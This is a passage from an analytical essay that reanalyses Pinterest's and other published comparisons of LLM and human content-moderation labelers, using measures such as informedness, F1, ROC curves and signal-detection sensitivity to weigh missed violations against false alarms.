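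The reconstruction matches the published figures slightly less closely for negative precision. For GPT-5 with the min FPR prompt, it gives −7.4, while the published figure is −7.8. The likely cause is that the share of violating items differs slightly between labelers. Another omitted column, "Pos. Prev.", appears to give this share for the items each labeler was scored on. Compared with the single reviewer, it is 0.3 or 0.4 points higher for the LLMs and 0.2 points lower for the majority of three. It should be the same for everyone if they all judged the same items, so a few labels are probably missing for some labelers. Using 57.8% for the reviewer and 58.2% for GPT-5 changes the −7.4 to −7.7. The effect is too small to alter any comparison between the reviewer and the LLMs, though it adds a little doubt to gaps of a few tenths of a point.

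### Three rows in detail

Gemini 2.5 Pro with the balanced prompt misses about 15 of the 580 violations, compared with the reviewer's 145, but it wrongly flags about 255 of the 420 acceptable items, compared with the reviewer's 55. It flags 82% of the set, although only 58% of the set is violating. Tian and colleagues present this row as a clear trade-off between recall and false positives. Whether anyone should accept that trade-off depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

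Gemini's F1 is only half a point below the reviewer's, even though Gemini wrongly flags almost five times as many items. The reviewer's F1 is 870/1,070, and Gemini's is about 1,131/1,401. Gemini's numerator and denominator are both about 30% larger, so the ratio is almost the same. A reader who looked only at F1 would think the two labelers were nearly equal.

GPT-5 with the balanced prompt has higher accuracy than the reviewer but lower informedness. Its recall is 13.5 points higher and its false-positive rate is 16.5 points higher, so its informedness is 3 points lower. Its accuracy is still higher because 58% of the gold set is violating, and 58% of 13.5 is slightly more than 42% of 16.5. On an evenly split set, its accuracy would have been 1.5 points below the reviewer's. The two accuracies would be equal at a violating share of 55%, so accuracy and informedness can rank two labelers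 differently even on a set this close to balanced.

The counts show how the three summary measures can disagree. Compared with the reviewer, GPT-5 catches 78 more violations and wrongly flags 69 more items, or about 0.9 wrong flags per extra catch. On this set, and starting from this reviewer, a labeler improves each measure if it adds fewer wrong flags per extra catch than the following:

| Measure | Break-even number of wrong flags per extra violation caught |
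|---|---|
| F1 | 1.46 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 |
| Informedness | 0.72 |

GPT-5 adds 0.9 wrong flags per extra catch, which is below the limits for F1 and accuracy but above the limit for informedness, so F1 and accuracy rise while informedness falls. With the balanced prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro adds about 1.5 wrong flags per extra catch, just over the limit for F1 and far over the other two.

GPT-5 with the min FPR prompt, which asks for caution, is the only LLM row with a false-positive rate no higher than the reviewer's. It wrongly flags about 2 fewer items than the reviewer, but it also catches about 60 fewer violations.

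The same prompt label means something very different for the Gemini models. With their min FPR prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro still have false-positive rates about 40 and 44 points above the reviewer's. They wrongly flag more than half of the acceptable items. "Min FPR" describes what the engineers wanted from the prompt, and the result has to be read from the column. Subtracting the balanced row from the min FPR row shows what the change of prompt did to each model:

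| Change from balanced to min FPR | Recall | False-positive rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.3 | −17.3 | +12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −3.0 | −4.2 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 | −23.8 | −17.0 | −6.8 |

The min FPR prompt helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reduced GPT-5's recall by more than it reduced its false positives. Tian and colleagues describe the min FPR and balanced prompts as if each were a single text used with every model, but they don't say which model the engineers used to tune them. Wording that makes one model cautious may have little effect on another. The table is therefore also risky to use as a ranking of models, since Gemini might have done better with a prompt written for it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o appear with the balanced prompt only.

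### Are the LLMs on par with one reviewer?

Tian and colleagues conclude from the table that LLMs "demonstrate quality on par with a single non-expert human" but still fall short of the specialists. Whether the first part is right depends heavily on the column:

| Metric | LLM rows at least as good as the reviewer | Range across the eight LLM rows |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 7 of 8 | −10.3 to +22.6 |
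| Negative precision | 7 of 8 | −7.8 to +20.5 |
| Markedness | 2 of 8 | −9.7 to +1.8 |
| Accuracy | 1 of 8 | −10.9 to +0.9 |
| F1 | 1 of 8 | −6.8 to +3.1 |
| False-positive rate | 1 of 8 | −0.5 to +57.2 |
| Precision | none | −23.0 to −1.0 |
| Informedness | none | −34.6 to −3.0 |

F1 gives the statement its best support, since six of the eight LLM rows are within 3 points of the reviewer. But 3 points of F1 can hide a great deal on this set. Two imaginary labelers help to show the scale of each column. One flags every item, and the other agrees with every gold label:

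| Imaginary labeler | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | −22.0 | −30.8 | +25.0 | −7.9 | +86.9 | −61.9 |
| Matches the gold labels | +20.0 | +11.2 | +25.0 | +18.7 | −13.1 | +38.1 |

A labeler that flags everything would score less than 8 points below the reviewer on F1. GPT-5 with the min FPR prompt does only slightly better, at −6.8, although it flags few acceptable items and has an informedness of about 52. The rows differ more on informedness, where flagging everything scores −61.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the balanced prompt scores −34.6, which means its advantage over guessing is less than half the reviewer's.

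The claim that the models are "on par" with the reviewer is defensible for GPT-5 with the balanced prompt, which is within about 3 points of the reviewer on accuracy, F1 and informedness, but the two make different mistakes. The reviewer misses a quarter of the violations and wrongly flags 13% of the acceptable items, while GPT-5 misses about 12% and wrongly flags about 30%. The claim is generous for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are 11 or 12 points behind the reviewer on informedness. For the Gemini models, it is wrong by every summary measure except F1.

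The comparison may also favor the LLMs somewhat, because Pinterest's engineers tuned both prompts on this gold set. As far as the published account shows, the reviewers had not practiced on these items.

The conclusion about the specialists follows from how the gold set works. The table has no row for a specialist, but one who agreed with every gold label would have the scores in the last row. GPT-5 with the balanced prompt is about 41 points of informedness below that perfect match. A specialist who labeled the items afresh would presumably disagree with some of the gold labels, so the real gap is probably smaller, but the table doesn't show by how much.

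### The age of the models

All of the LLMs in the table are out of date. Google's *model versions* gives June 17, 2025 as the release date of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since September 2026, Google has offered them only to customers who had used them before, and in October it released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. It recommends replacing them with GPT-6 series models.

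Newer OpenAI models did better in the table. With the balanced prompt, the deficit in informedness shrank from 12.3 points for GPT-4o, first released in 2024, to 11.0 for GPT-4.1 and 3.0 for GPT-5, both from 2025. Pinterest has since tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have replaced those too. The table is therefore poor evidence of how well an LLM could do on this gold set today. A newer model might do better, or it might do worse because it responds differently to the old prompts.

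The shutdowns also affect Pinterest's own system stability check, which reruns an old test on the original model. Pinterest can't do this once the provider has switched that model off. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep access. Otherwise Pinterest will have to set a new baseline with a replacement model, and it will need to do so while both models are still running if it wants to measure how much the switch changes the scores.

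## Weighing missed violations against false alarms

With the balanced prompt, GPT-5 catches more violations but also wrongly flags more content. Whether the extra catches are worth the extra wrong flags depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common violations are.

### A rule for choosing between two labelers

Let p be the violating share of the items that the labeler will work on, which may be very different from the violating share of the gold set. Let C_M be the cost of a missed violation and C_F the cost of a false alarm. Costs can include any kind of harm, not just money. The expected cost per item is then

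p·(1 − recall)·C_M + (1 − p)·FPR·C_F.

Suppose a stricter labeler has a recall higher by ΔRecall and a false-positive rate higher by ΔFPR than a more lenient one. Switching to the stricter labeler saves p·ΔRecall·C_M in misses and adds (1 − p)·ΔFPR·C_F in false alarms, so it is the better choice if

ΔRecall/ΔFPR > [(1 − p)/p] × [C_F/C_M].

In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett derive an equivalent rule and give an example in which negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one. If both errors are weighted equally, the right-hand side of the rule is 5. If a miss is weighted 25 times as heavily as a false alarm, it falls to 1/5. This change in weighting alone can change which classifier is best.

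GPT-5's recall is 13.5 points higher than the reviewer's and its false-positive rate is 16.5 points higher, so ΔRecall/ΔFPR is 0.82. GPT-5 is the better choice when this ratio exceeds the threshold. If misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the rule picks whichever is more accurate, which on the gold set is GPT-5 because the threshold there is 0.72. Informedness fixes the threshold at 1 and so favors the reviewer. If only 1% of items were violating, the threshold at equal weights would be 99, and GPT-5 would be the better choice only if a miss counted more than about 121 times as much as a false alarm.

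| Violating share where the labeler works | GPT-5 is better if a miss costs more than | Cost of a miss that informedness assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.89 false alarms | 0.72 false alarms |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 10% | 11 | 9 |
| 1% | 121 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1,221 | 999 |

These figures apply to other content only if both labelers have the same error rates there as on the gold set, which is doubtful because the gold set contains so many edge cases. The figures also give every miss the same weight. If GPT-5 mostly missed mild violations and the reviewer missed severe ones, each GPT-5 miss should count for less than each reviewer miss.

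### The costs that informedness assumes

Informedness agrees with the cost rule only if C_M/C_F equals (1 − p)/p, which gives the last column of the table. A team that chooses a labeler by informedness and uses it where 1% of items are violating in effect treats one miss as being as bad as 99 false alarms. If 10% of items were violating, the team would be treating one miss as being as bad as nine false alarms.

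Youden wrote in 1950 that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits quotes this line and corrects it, because it holds only when half the population is ill. Smits invents a test with three possible cut-offs and applies it to two groups of 120 people, with prevalences of 25% and 75%. Youden's index picks the middle cut-off for both groups. In the 25% group, that choice gives one missed patient the same weight as three healthy people wrongly diagnosed, while in the 75% group it gives one wrong diagnosis the same weight as three missed patients. As Smits says, it is hard to imagine an oncologist caring more or less about a missed lung cancer depending on the patient's sex, just because the disease is more common in men.

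The same objection applies when a platform compares labelers for two countries, because a missed threat is presumably as bad where threats are rare as where they are common.

Sometimes the changing ratio does make sense, though. Smits gives the example of a health system that tests two populations. One is mostly healthy, and a positive screening result only sends someone to a doctor. The other is mostly ill, and a positive result may lead to an invasive procedure, so a false alarm does much more harm there. An LLM that scans a whole platform and passes suspicious posts to people resembles the screening test, while a labeler that makes final removal decisions on a queue of suspicious posts is closer to the second test. Informedness shifts the weights in the right direction for both, but it would get the exact ratio right only by coincidence.

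Choosing a threshold by its accuracy on a gold set also implicitly weights misses against false alarms. On Pinterest's set, accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.72. If 1% of content is violating, choosing that threshold treats one miss as equal to about 137 false alarms.

### The ROC plane

These comparisons are easier to see on a graph with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. This graph is called the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) plane. Each labeler is a point. A perfect labeler is in the top left corner, one that flags nothing is in the bottom left, and one that flags everything is in the top right. Labelers that guess at random lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right, and a labeler's informedness is its height above that diagonal. Labelers with the same expected cost lie on a straight line whose slope is the right-hand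 side of the cost rule.

A point that is both higher and further left than another is better, whatever the relative harm of missed violations and false alarms. GPT-5 with the balanced prompt beats GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on both counts. The majority vote of three reviewers also beats a single reviewer on both, though the extra reviews cost more.

Costs matter for the remaining comparisons, but some labelers can be ruled out without knowing them. Provost and Fawcett draw the convex hull of the points, the outline that a rubber band would make if stretched around them. Only labelers on its upper left edge can ever have the lowest expected cost. Of the nine single labelers in Pinterest's table, three are on that edge. With the reviewer's reconstructed rates (recall 75%, false-positive rate 13.1%), each is cheapest over this range:

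| Cheapest choice | Cost of a miss in false alarms, 58% violating | Cost of a miss in false alarms, 1% violating |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | below 0.13 | below 17 |
| One reviewer | 0.13 to 0.89 | 17 to 121 |
| GPT-5 (balanced) | 0.89 to 2.5 | 121 to 343 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (balanced) | 2.5 to 11 | 343 to about 1,550 |
| Flag everything | above 11 | above about 1,550 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores more than 25 points below the reviewer on informedness, yet it has the lowest weighted error of these labelers on the gold set's mix of items if, for example, a miss counts as much as five false alarms. The weighting at which flagging everything becomes better than using Gemini is the least certain of the thresholds, because it depends on the roughly 2.5% of violations that Gemini misses.

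### Strictness and the ability to discriminate

Two labelers can have different rates of missed violations and false alarms because one is better at telling violating items from acceptable ones, or because one needs less evidence before it flags something. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared models on roughly balanced samples from seven safety benchmarks. Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini had similar accuracy, 82.7% and 84.7%, but Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 6% and missed 25%.

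A labeler that can't tell violations from acceptable items needs better training or a better model, while one that is too strict or too lenient may only need a different cut-off. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* about AI agents that must decide whether to use a software tool. Two of their models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 65% and 64%, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

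Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures the two abilities separately. It assumes that each item gives the labeler some amount of evidence of a violation, and that the labeler flags the item if the evidence exceeds a cut-off. In the simplest version, the evidence follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) for acceptable items and another, further to the right and equally wide, for violating items. The distance between the two centers, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

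d′ = z(recall) − z(FPR).

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The reviewer flags 13.1% of acceptable items, so the cut-off lies 1.12 standard deviations above the center of the bell curve for acceptable items. The reviewer flags 75% of violating items, so the same cut-off lies 0.67 standard deviations below the center of the curve for violating items. The centers are therefore 1.80 standard deviations apart.

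The position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centers is the criterion:

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(FPR)].

A positive c means a lenient labeler and a negative c a strict one. The next table gives both measures, using the reconstructed rates:

| Labeler | Recall | False-positive rate | Informedness | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 75.0% | 13.1% | 61.9 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
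| GPT-5 (balanced) | 88.5% | 29.6% | 58.9 | 1.74 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (balanced) | 97.5% | 60.8% | 36.7 | 1.69 | −1.12 |
| GPT-5 (min FPR) | 64.7% | 12.6% | 52.1 | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (balanced) | 97.6% | 70.3% | 27.3 | 1.44 | −1.26 |
| GPT-4.1 (balanced) | 84.0% | 33.1% | 50.9 | 1.43 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (min FPR) | 94.5% | 56.6% | 37.9 | 1.43 | −0.88 |
| GPT-4o (balanced) | 81.6% | 32.0% | 49.6 | 1.37 | −0.22 |
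| Gemini 2.5 Flash (min FPR) | 92.3% | 53.0% | 39.3 | 1.35 | −0.75 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro with the balanced prompt is 14 points behind GPT-4.1 on informedness but ahead of it on d′. Under the signal-detection model, this means Gemini is better at distinguishing violations from acceptable content but scores poorly on informedness because it is so strict. If both had the reviewer's false-positive rate and kept their current d′, Gemini's recall would be about 71% and GPT-4.1's about 62%.

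That prediction is uncertain, partly because d′ is very sensitive to small changes in recall when recall is close to 100%. If the reviewer's recall were 74% instead of 75%, all the LLMs' recalls would also fall by a point, and Gemini's d′ would drop from 1.69 to 1.54. If it were 76%, Gemini's d′ would rise to 1.90 and overtake the reviewer's. GPT-4.1's would stay between 1.39 and 1.47. Gemini stays ahead of GPT-4.1 in both cases, but its position relative to GPT-5 and the reviewer changes.

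The equal widths of the bell curves are another weak point. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested how well three small LLMs' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones on factual questions. In all 42 conditions the evidence was more spread out for right answers, by a factor that the reported slopes put at roughly 1.2 to 1.9. An adjusted measure allows for this:

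d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [s·z(recall) − z(FPR)],

where s is the spread for violating items divided by the spread for acceptable ones. With s = 1.5 for every labeler, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 2.09, GPT-5 1.83, the reviewer 1.67 and GPT-4.1 1.51, so both Gemini and GPT-5 would be ahead of the reviewer. Factual questions aren't moderation decisions, and nobody can estimate s from a single point per labeler. Gemini's lead over GPT-4.1 would disappear only if s were below about 0.74, but the order of the reviewer and the best LLMs depends on an assumption that Pinterest's figures can't test.

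A better comparison uses several operating points for each labeler. If a labeler scores each item, a team can vary the cut-off and trace a curve on the ROC plane. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random violating item scores higher than a random acceptable one. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) uses accuracy and F1 to describe how models behave at their chosen cut-offs, and AUROC to describe how well they separate violating items from acceptable ones. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, some labelers use their own cut-off, while others have theirs set so that they flag the same share of comments as the gold labels. Matching the share in this way removes much of the difference in strictness.

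### What a prompt changes

Pinterest's results suggest that changing a prompt can affect how well a model tells violating items from acceptable ones, as well as how strict it is. If the min FPR prompt had only made GPT-5 more lenient, its recall at a false-positive rate of 12.6% should have been about 72%. It was about 65%, and d′ fell from 1.74 to 1.52, so the prompt seems to have made GPT-5 somewhat worse at telling the items apart. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same change of prompt raised informedness by 12 points while d′ fell from 1.44 to 1.35. The improvement apparently came from flagging less, not from better judgment, although the high recalls make those two d′ figures uncertain.

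In the Google study, Thomas and colleagues added five sample comments with verdicts and keywords to a prompt that otherwise contained only the policy, and the effect varied by model and policy. On violent extremism, the smaller model became stricter and more discerning. Its recall rose from 68.2% to 85.5%, its false-positive rate from 6.8% to 11.8%, and its d′ from 1.96 to 2.24. On harassment, the larger model mostly just became stricter. Its recall rose 2.2 points and its false-positive rate 4.5 points, while d′ was almost unchanged at 2.40 and 2.45.

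More policy detail can also make models flag either more or fewer posts. Majumdar and colleagues found that models flagged fewer random Bluesky posts when the instructions became more detailed. About 95% of decisions stayed the same, but 1–2% of posts went from flagged to unflagged when the prompt included rationales, which is a large change given that fewer than 3% of posts in the sample were violating. In a newer Pinterest test, Dobi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 with the complete policy document had a recall 10 points higher and a false-positive rate 5 points higher than in its high-reasoning setting.

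How often a model flags posts can also depend on whether "Yes" or "No" stands for a flag. Dong and colleagues reversed their question so that "No" meant using the tool, and found that for four of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act had come mainly from a bias toward answering "No". A moderation prompt that asks whether a post breaks the policy might therefore produce fewer flags than one that asks whether the post is acceptable.

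Dong and colleagues changed strictness more cleanly by adjusting a model's internal activations, which shifted the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. This requires access to the model's internals, so a platform that rents a closed model can't do it. Temperature, the setting that controls how random an LLM's output is, is a poor substitute. When Cacioli raised it, the criterion and measured sensitivity both changed, and one model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59% to 34%.

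A strict labeler also differs from a strict policy. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes moderation in which each deployment sets its own strictness, and the correct labels change with it. Flagging a post can be a false alarm under a lenient policy but a correct detection under a strict one, so a team that adopts a stricter policy needs new gold labels as well as a new prompt.

### Choosing a target for the prompt

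Tian and colleagues say their min FPR and balanced prompts came from two rounds of tuning with different targets. Dobi and colleagues give a more precise target for their measurement prompts, which is the lowest false-positive rate that still meets a recall requirement. Provost and Fawcett discuss the reverse, the highest recall within a limit on false positives, which is known as the Neyman–Pearson criterion. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022), a study of automated moderation from before LLMs were widespread, aims for the highest recall at high precision and suggests human-level precision as the minimum.

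Applied to Pinterest's eight LLM rows, these targets lead to different choices:

| Target | Best LLM row | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest informedness | GPT-5 (balanced) | 88.5% | 29.6% |
| Lowest false-positive rate with recall of at least 60% | GPT-5 (min FPR) | 64.7% | 12.6% |
| The same, with recall of at least 90% | Gemini 2.5 Flash (min FPR) | 92.3% | 53.0% |
| The same, with recall of at least 95% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (balanced) | 97.5% | 60.8% |
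| Highest recall with no more false positives than the reviewer | GPT-5 (min FPR) | 64.7% | 12.6% |
| Highest recall with precision at least equal to the reviewer's | None | – | – |

Informedness gives a point of recall the same weight as a point of false-positive rate, whatever the labeler's current rates. A 90% recall requirement rules out any labeler below 90%, however few false positives it produces, and gives no credit for recall above that level. This suits a team with a firm obligation, such as a promise to catch nearly all threats, but a small increase in the requirement can add many false positives. Raising it from 88% to 90% would replace GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and add 23 points to the false-positive rate.

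The team could avoid most of that increase by using two labelers. If it sent a random five-sixths of the items to GPT-5 and the rest to Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with the balanced prompt, the combined recall would be 90% and the false-positive rate about 35%. Gemini 2.5 Flash isn't on the edge of the convex hull, so some mixture of labelers always does better than it does.

### Which error matters for which use

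The consequences of a false alarm depend on what happens after the flag. When a flag removes a post automatically, a false alarm silences someone who broke no rule. Thomas and colleagues argue that full automation needs minimum levels of both precision and recall, ideally above those of human reviewers, and that any appeal should go to a different labeler.

For pre-filtering, as in Google's pilot, high recall is the priority, because a false alarm only adds an unnecessary review, while a violation that the filter clears may never reach a person. Suppose GPT-5 filters 100,000 items, 1% of them violating, with the same error rates as on the gold set. Compared with the min FPR prompt, the balanced prompt would catch 238 more of the 1,000 violations and send reviewers 16,830 more acceptable items. At 8 cents per review, a price that Thomas and colleagues quote from a commercial labeling service,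 those extra reviews would cost about $1,350, or $5.66 for each extra violation caught. That may be worth paying to catch threats of violence but not mild profanity.

Rapid escalation, for example during a terrorist attack, also favors recall. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a platform might accept low precision for a short time, at the risk of more appeals, but would need high precision to keep such a system running. When an LLM double-checks human decisions, the platform can look for missed violations by sending doubtful approvals to more reviewers, or for false alarms by sending them doubtful removals. Measuring prevalence favors a low false-positive rate, because false alarms can outnumber real detections when violations are rare.

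A labeler that estimates the probability of a violation should flag an item if that probability is above C_F/(C_F + C_M), which is 10% when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. This works only if the probabilities match how often violations actually occur, and all six general-purpose LLMs that Hu tested were overconfident. Hu corrected much of this by rescaling each model's confidence, which didn't change any of its original decisions.

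The cost rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how a platform's existing choices weigh misses against false alarms. If 1% of posts are violating, a platform that removes posts using GPT-5 with the balanced prompt instead of the min FPR prompt is treating a miss as at least as bad as 71 false alarms, whether or not anyone there has considered the trade-off. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) argues that companies should make such trade-offs explicitly, as product and policy decisions, and then check whether their systems follow them. At Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues used signal detection theory to estimate the cut-offs that human labelers applied to content affecting different groups of people. Labelers could be equally good at spotting violations in two groups' posts and still need less evidence to flag one group's, which a single accuracy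 figure wouldn't reveal.

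## What comparisons of human reviewers and language models have found

Pinterest has since repeated its comparison with newer models, and this time one scored higher than the reviewer. Other published results range from people performing far better than LLMs to LLMs finding several times as many violations as a platform's own moderation. Some of this variation comes from newer models, and most of the rest comes from who the people were, who decided the correct labels and which metric the researchers reported.

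### Newer models against one Pinterest reviewer

Dobi and colleagues give results for two policy areas, which they call A and B. Zero again stands for one reviewer's score, and specialists again set the gold labels. These are the results for single models, in percentage points:

| Area | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4.3 | +4.0 | +0.2 | +3.3 | +0.7 |
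| A | GPT-5.4 (full policy text) | −2.3 | +2.0 | +0.2 | +2.3 | −0.3 |
| A | GPT-5.4 (high) | +1.7 | −8.0 | −3.8 | −2.7 | −5.3 |
| A | Claude Opus 4.6 | +1.7 | −14.0 | −8.8 | −2.7 | −11.3 |
| A | GPT-5 (baseline prompt) | −8.6 | −8.4 | −8.5 | +4.5 | −12.9 |
| B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −3.6 | +8.2 | +2.4 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| B | Claude Opus 4.6 | −3.9 | −4.1 | −4.1 | +2.1 | −6.3 |
| B | GPT-5.4 (high) | −0.2 | −7.5 | −4.5 | −0.6 | −6.9 |

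The "high" setting makes GPT-5.4 reason for longer. Pinterest had tuned the prompts for area A to keep false positives low. For area B, it used the production prompt as it was before specialists reviewed it.

In Dobi and colleagues' table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than the reviewer on both informedness and F1 in both areas, although they write that the best single models "trail the single-review baseline modestly". That description fits GPT-5.4 better. In the older comparison by Tian and colleagues, no LLM matched the reviewer on informedness.

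Gemini's lead comes from its higher recall. In area B it catches about 8 more of every 100 violations than the reviewer, but wrongly flags about 4 more of every 100 acceptable items. If 1% of content were violating, weighing misses against false positives would favor Gemini over the reviewer only if a miss were worse than about 45 false positives. Pinterest uses these labels to measure prevalence, which requires few false positives, so GPT-5.4 (high) may suit it better despite its lower informedness.

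The models also responded very differently to prompts with the same purpose. In area A, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 18 fewer of every 100 violations than Gemini. In area B, Opus's recall was 4 points below the reviewer's, and it wrongly flagged more items than the reviewer instead of fewer. A platform that tested only area A might have concluded that Opus is a very lenient labeler.

The area A figures are slightly inconsistent. GPT-5.4 (high) and Opus have the same false-positive rate and the same precision, but Opus catches fewer violations. If both were scored on the same items, this could happen only if neither wrongly flagged anything, which would make their precision 100%. But their precision was below 100%, because a panel of three LLMs had higher precision than either. Either Pinterest scored the models on slightly different items or one of the entries is wrong. In both cases, Gemini's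 0.7-point lead in area A is too small to rely on.

### When reviewers supply the correct answers

People did much better in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, a study from the advertising technology company Zefr. It concerns brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content that the advertiser wants to avoid. Professional reviewers and six LLMs judged 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, in about a dozen languages, using at most the first 60 seconds of each. The reviewers found 823 of the videos risky and 677 safe. The last two columns below follow from those counts and the published precision and recall:

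| Labeler | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 98% | 97% | 0.98 | 2% | 95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 0.91 | 17% | 78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 0.91 | 23% | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 0.87 | 6% | 77 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 87% | 86% | 0.86 | 16% | 70 |

The researchers call the Gemini models the best overall because of their F1 scores, but GPT-4o matches them on informedness. Gemini 2.0 Flash has slightly higher recall than the reviewers, but it wrongly flags nearly a quarter of the safe videos. The method may explain some of these false flags. For each risk category, the researchers asked a model several yes-or-no questions and flagged the video if any answer was yes. A model with an independent 5% chance of wrongly answering yes to each of four questions would flag 18.5% of safe videos.

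The 17-point gap between the reviewers and the best model is hard to interpret because the reviewers' own labels were the reference. The human score came from a senior colleague's check of a sample of their decisions, so a reviewer's mistake lowered it only if the mistake was in that sample and the colleague noticed it. When a model disagreed with a reviewer's unchecked decision, the disagreement counted against the model even if the model was right.

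All six models flagged a clip about the fictional serial killer Dexter as containing death or injury, but the reviewer didn't. The senior colleague sided with the models. Without this check, six correct answers would have counted as errors. Many of the models' mistakes were real, however. For example, all six flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content.

Even if the true gap is smaller, it has to be weighed against the difference in cost. The human reviewers cost $974 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost $28 for the same videos.

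The Google study, which tested the 2023 model PaLM 2, used human verdicts as the entire reference. Thomas and colleagues went further than most, though, and looked at who was right when the model and the raters disagreed. That happened in 5,896 of 80,000 decisions, or 7.4%. The researchers judged 100 disagreements for each of four policies:

| Policy | Disagreement rate | Rater right | LLM right | Context missing | Implied lead in accuracy |
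|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 8.9% | 43 | 49 | 8 | LLM by 0.5 points |
| Violent extremism | 8.9% | 50 | 34 | 16 | Raters by 1.4 points |
| Harassment | 9.9% | 47 | 43 | 10 | Raters by 0.4 points |
| Election misinformation | 1.8% | 52 | 43 | 5 | Raters by 0.2 points |

The last column follows from the others and isn't in the study. When two labelers agree on a yes-or-no label, both are right or both are wrong, so those items don't affect the difference in their accuracy. That difference equals the disagreement rate multiplied by the gap between the two "right" shares. For violent extremism, it is 8.9% × (0.50 − 0.34), or 1.4 percentage points.

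Rechecking only the disagreements gives a biased estimate of either labeler's accuracy, but a valid estimate of the difference between them. Averaged over the four policies, the raters were about 0.4 points more accurate than the model, which had seemed to be 7 points worse. This result depends on the researchers having judged correctly. They had no training in Google's policies and, unlike the raters, couldn't see the page where a comment appeared. They also checked 500 of the original labels and thought that up to 2% of the "violating" ones and 8% of the "non-violating" ones were wrong.

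### Leaving out the disputed posts

Another way to deal with doubtful labels is to drop them. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, tested seven models on text posts from Bluesky. They compared the models' decisions with Bluesky's moderation labels and with labels from two of the researchers, who followed Bluesky's one-sentence definitions. To calculate recall and specificity, they kept only the posts on which all three human labels agreed.

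Three of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. They caught 81–97% of the violating posts and passed 91–100% of the acceptable ones. Four proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 72–98% and passed 93–99%. On clear cases, a platform or a user could therefore run a small model privately without losing much accuracy.

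These figures can't show how the models compare with people, because they cover only posts on which all the human labelers agreed, so each labeler automatically scores 100%. Keeping only those posts also removes many of the hard cases. In the test for rudeness, pairs of human labelers agreed on 83–92% of posts. When three yes-or-no labels aren't unanimous, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the researchers must have dropped 17–21% of the posts.

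In a fairer comparison, which uses all the rudeness posts, the models agreed with Bluesky's labels 84–91% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another. A model could therefore plausibly substitute for another person reading the same definition, though the people and models could all be misreading it in the same way.

Results also varied by category. For rudeness, the models caught 95–98% of the clear violations and passed 91–96% of the clearly acceptable posts. (The abstract reverses this.) For intolerance and threats, the models passed at least 98% of acceptable posts, but most models caught a far smaller share of violations.

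Some results reflect other software as well as the language models. In the test for threats, Microsoft's content filter blocked 324 of the posts sent to GPT-4o, and the researchers counted each as a flag. They also left out posts on which a model exceeded its length limit, including 43 rudeness posts for one of the open-weight models. A platform couldn't leave such posts out, so it would need a rule for handling them.

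### One rater and the crowd

*"You" Is Not Toxic* compares a single human rater with newer LLMs, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It uses 1.25 million comments from news sites. A comment counts as toxic if at least half of its crowd raters (usually four) called it toxic, and 7.6% of the comments do. For the human baseline, the researchers picked one of each comment's raters at random and compared that person's answer with the majority answer among the others.

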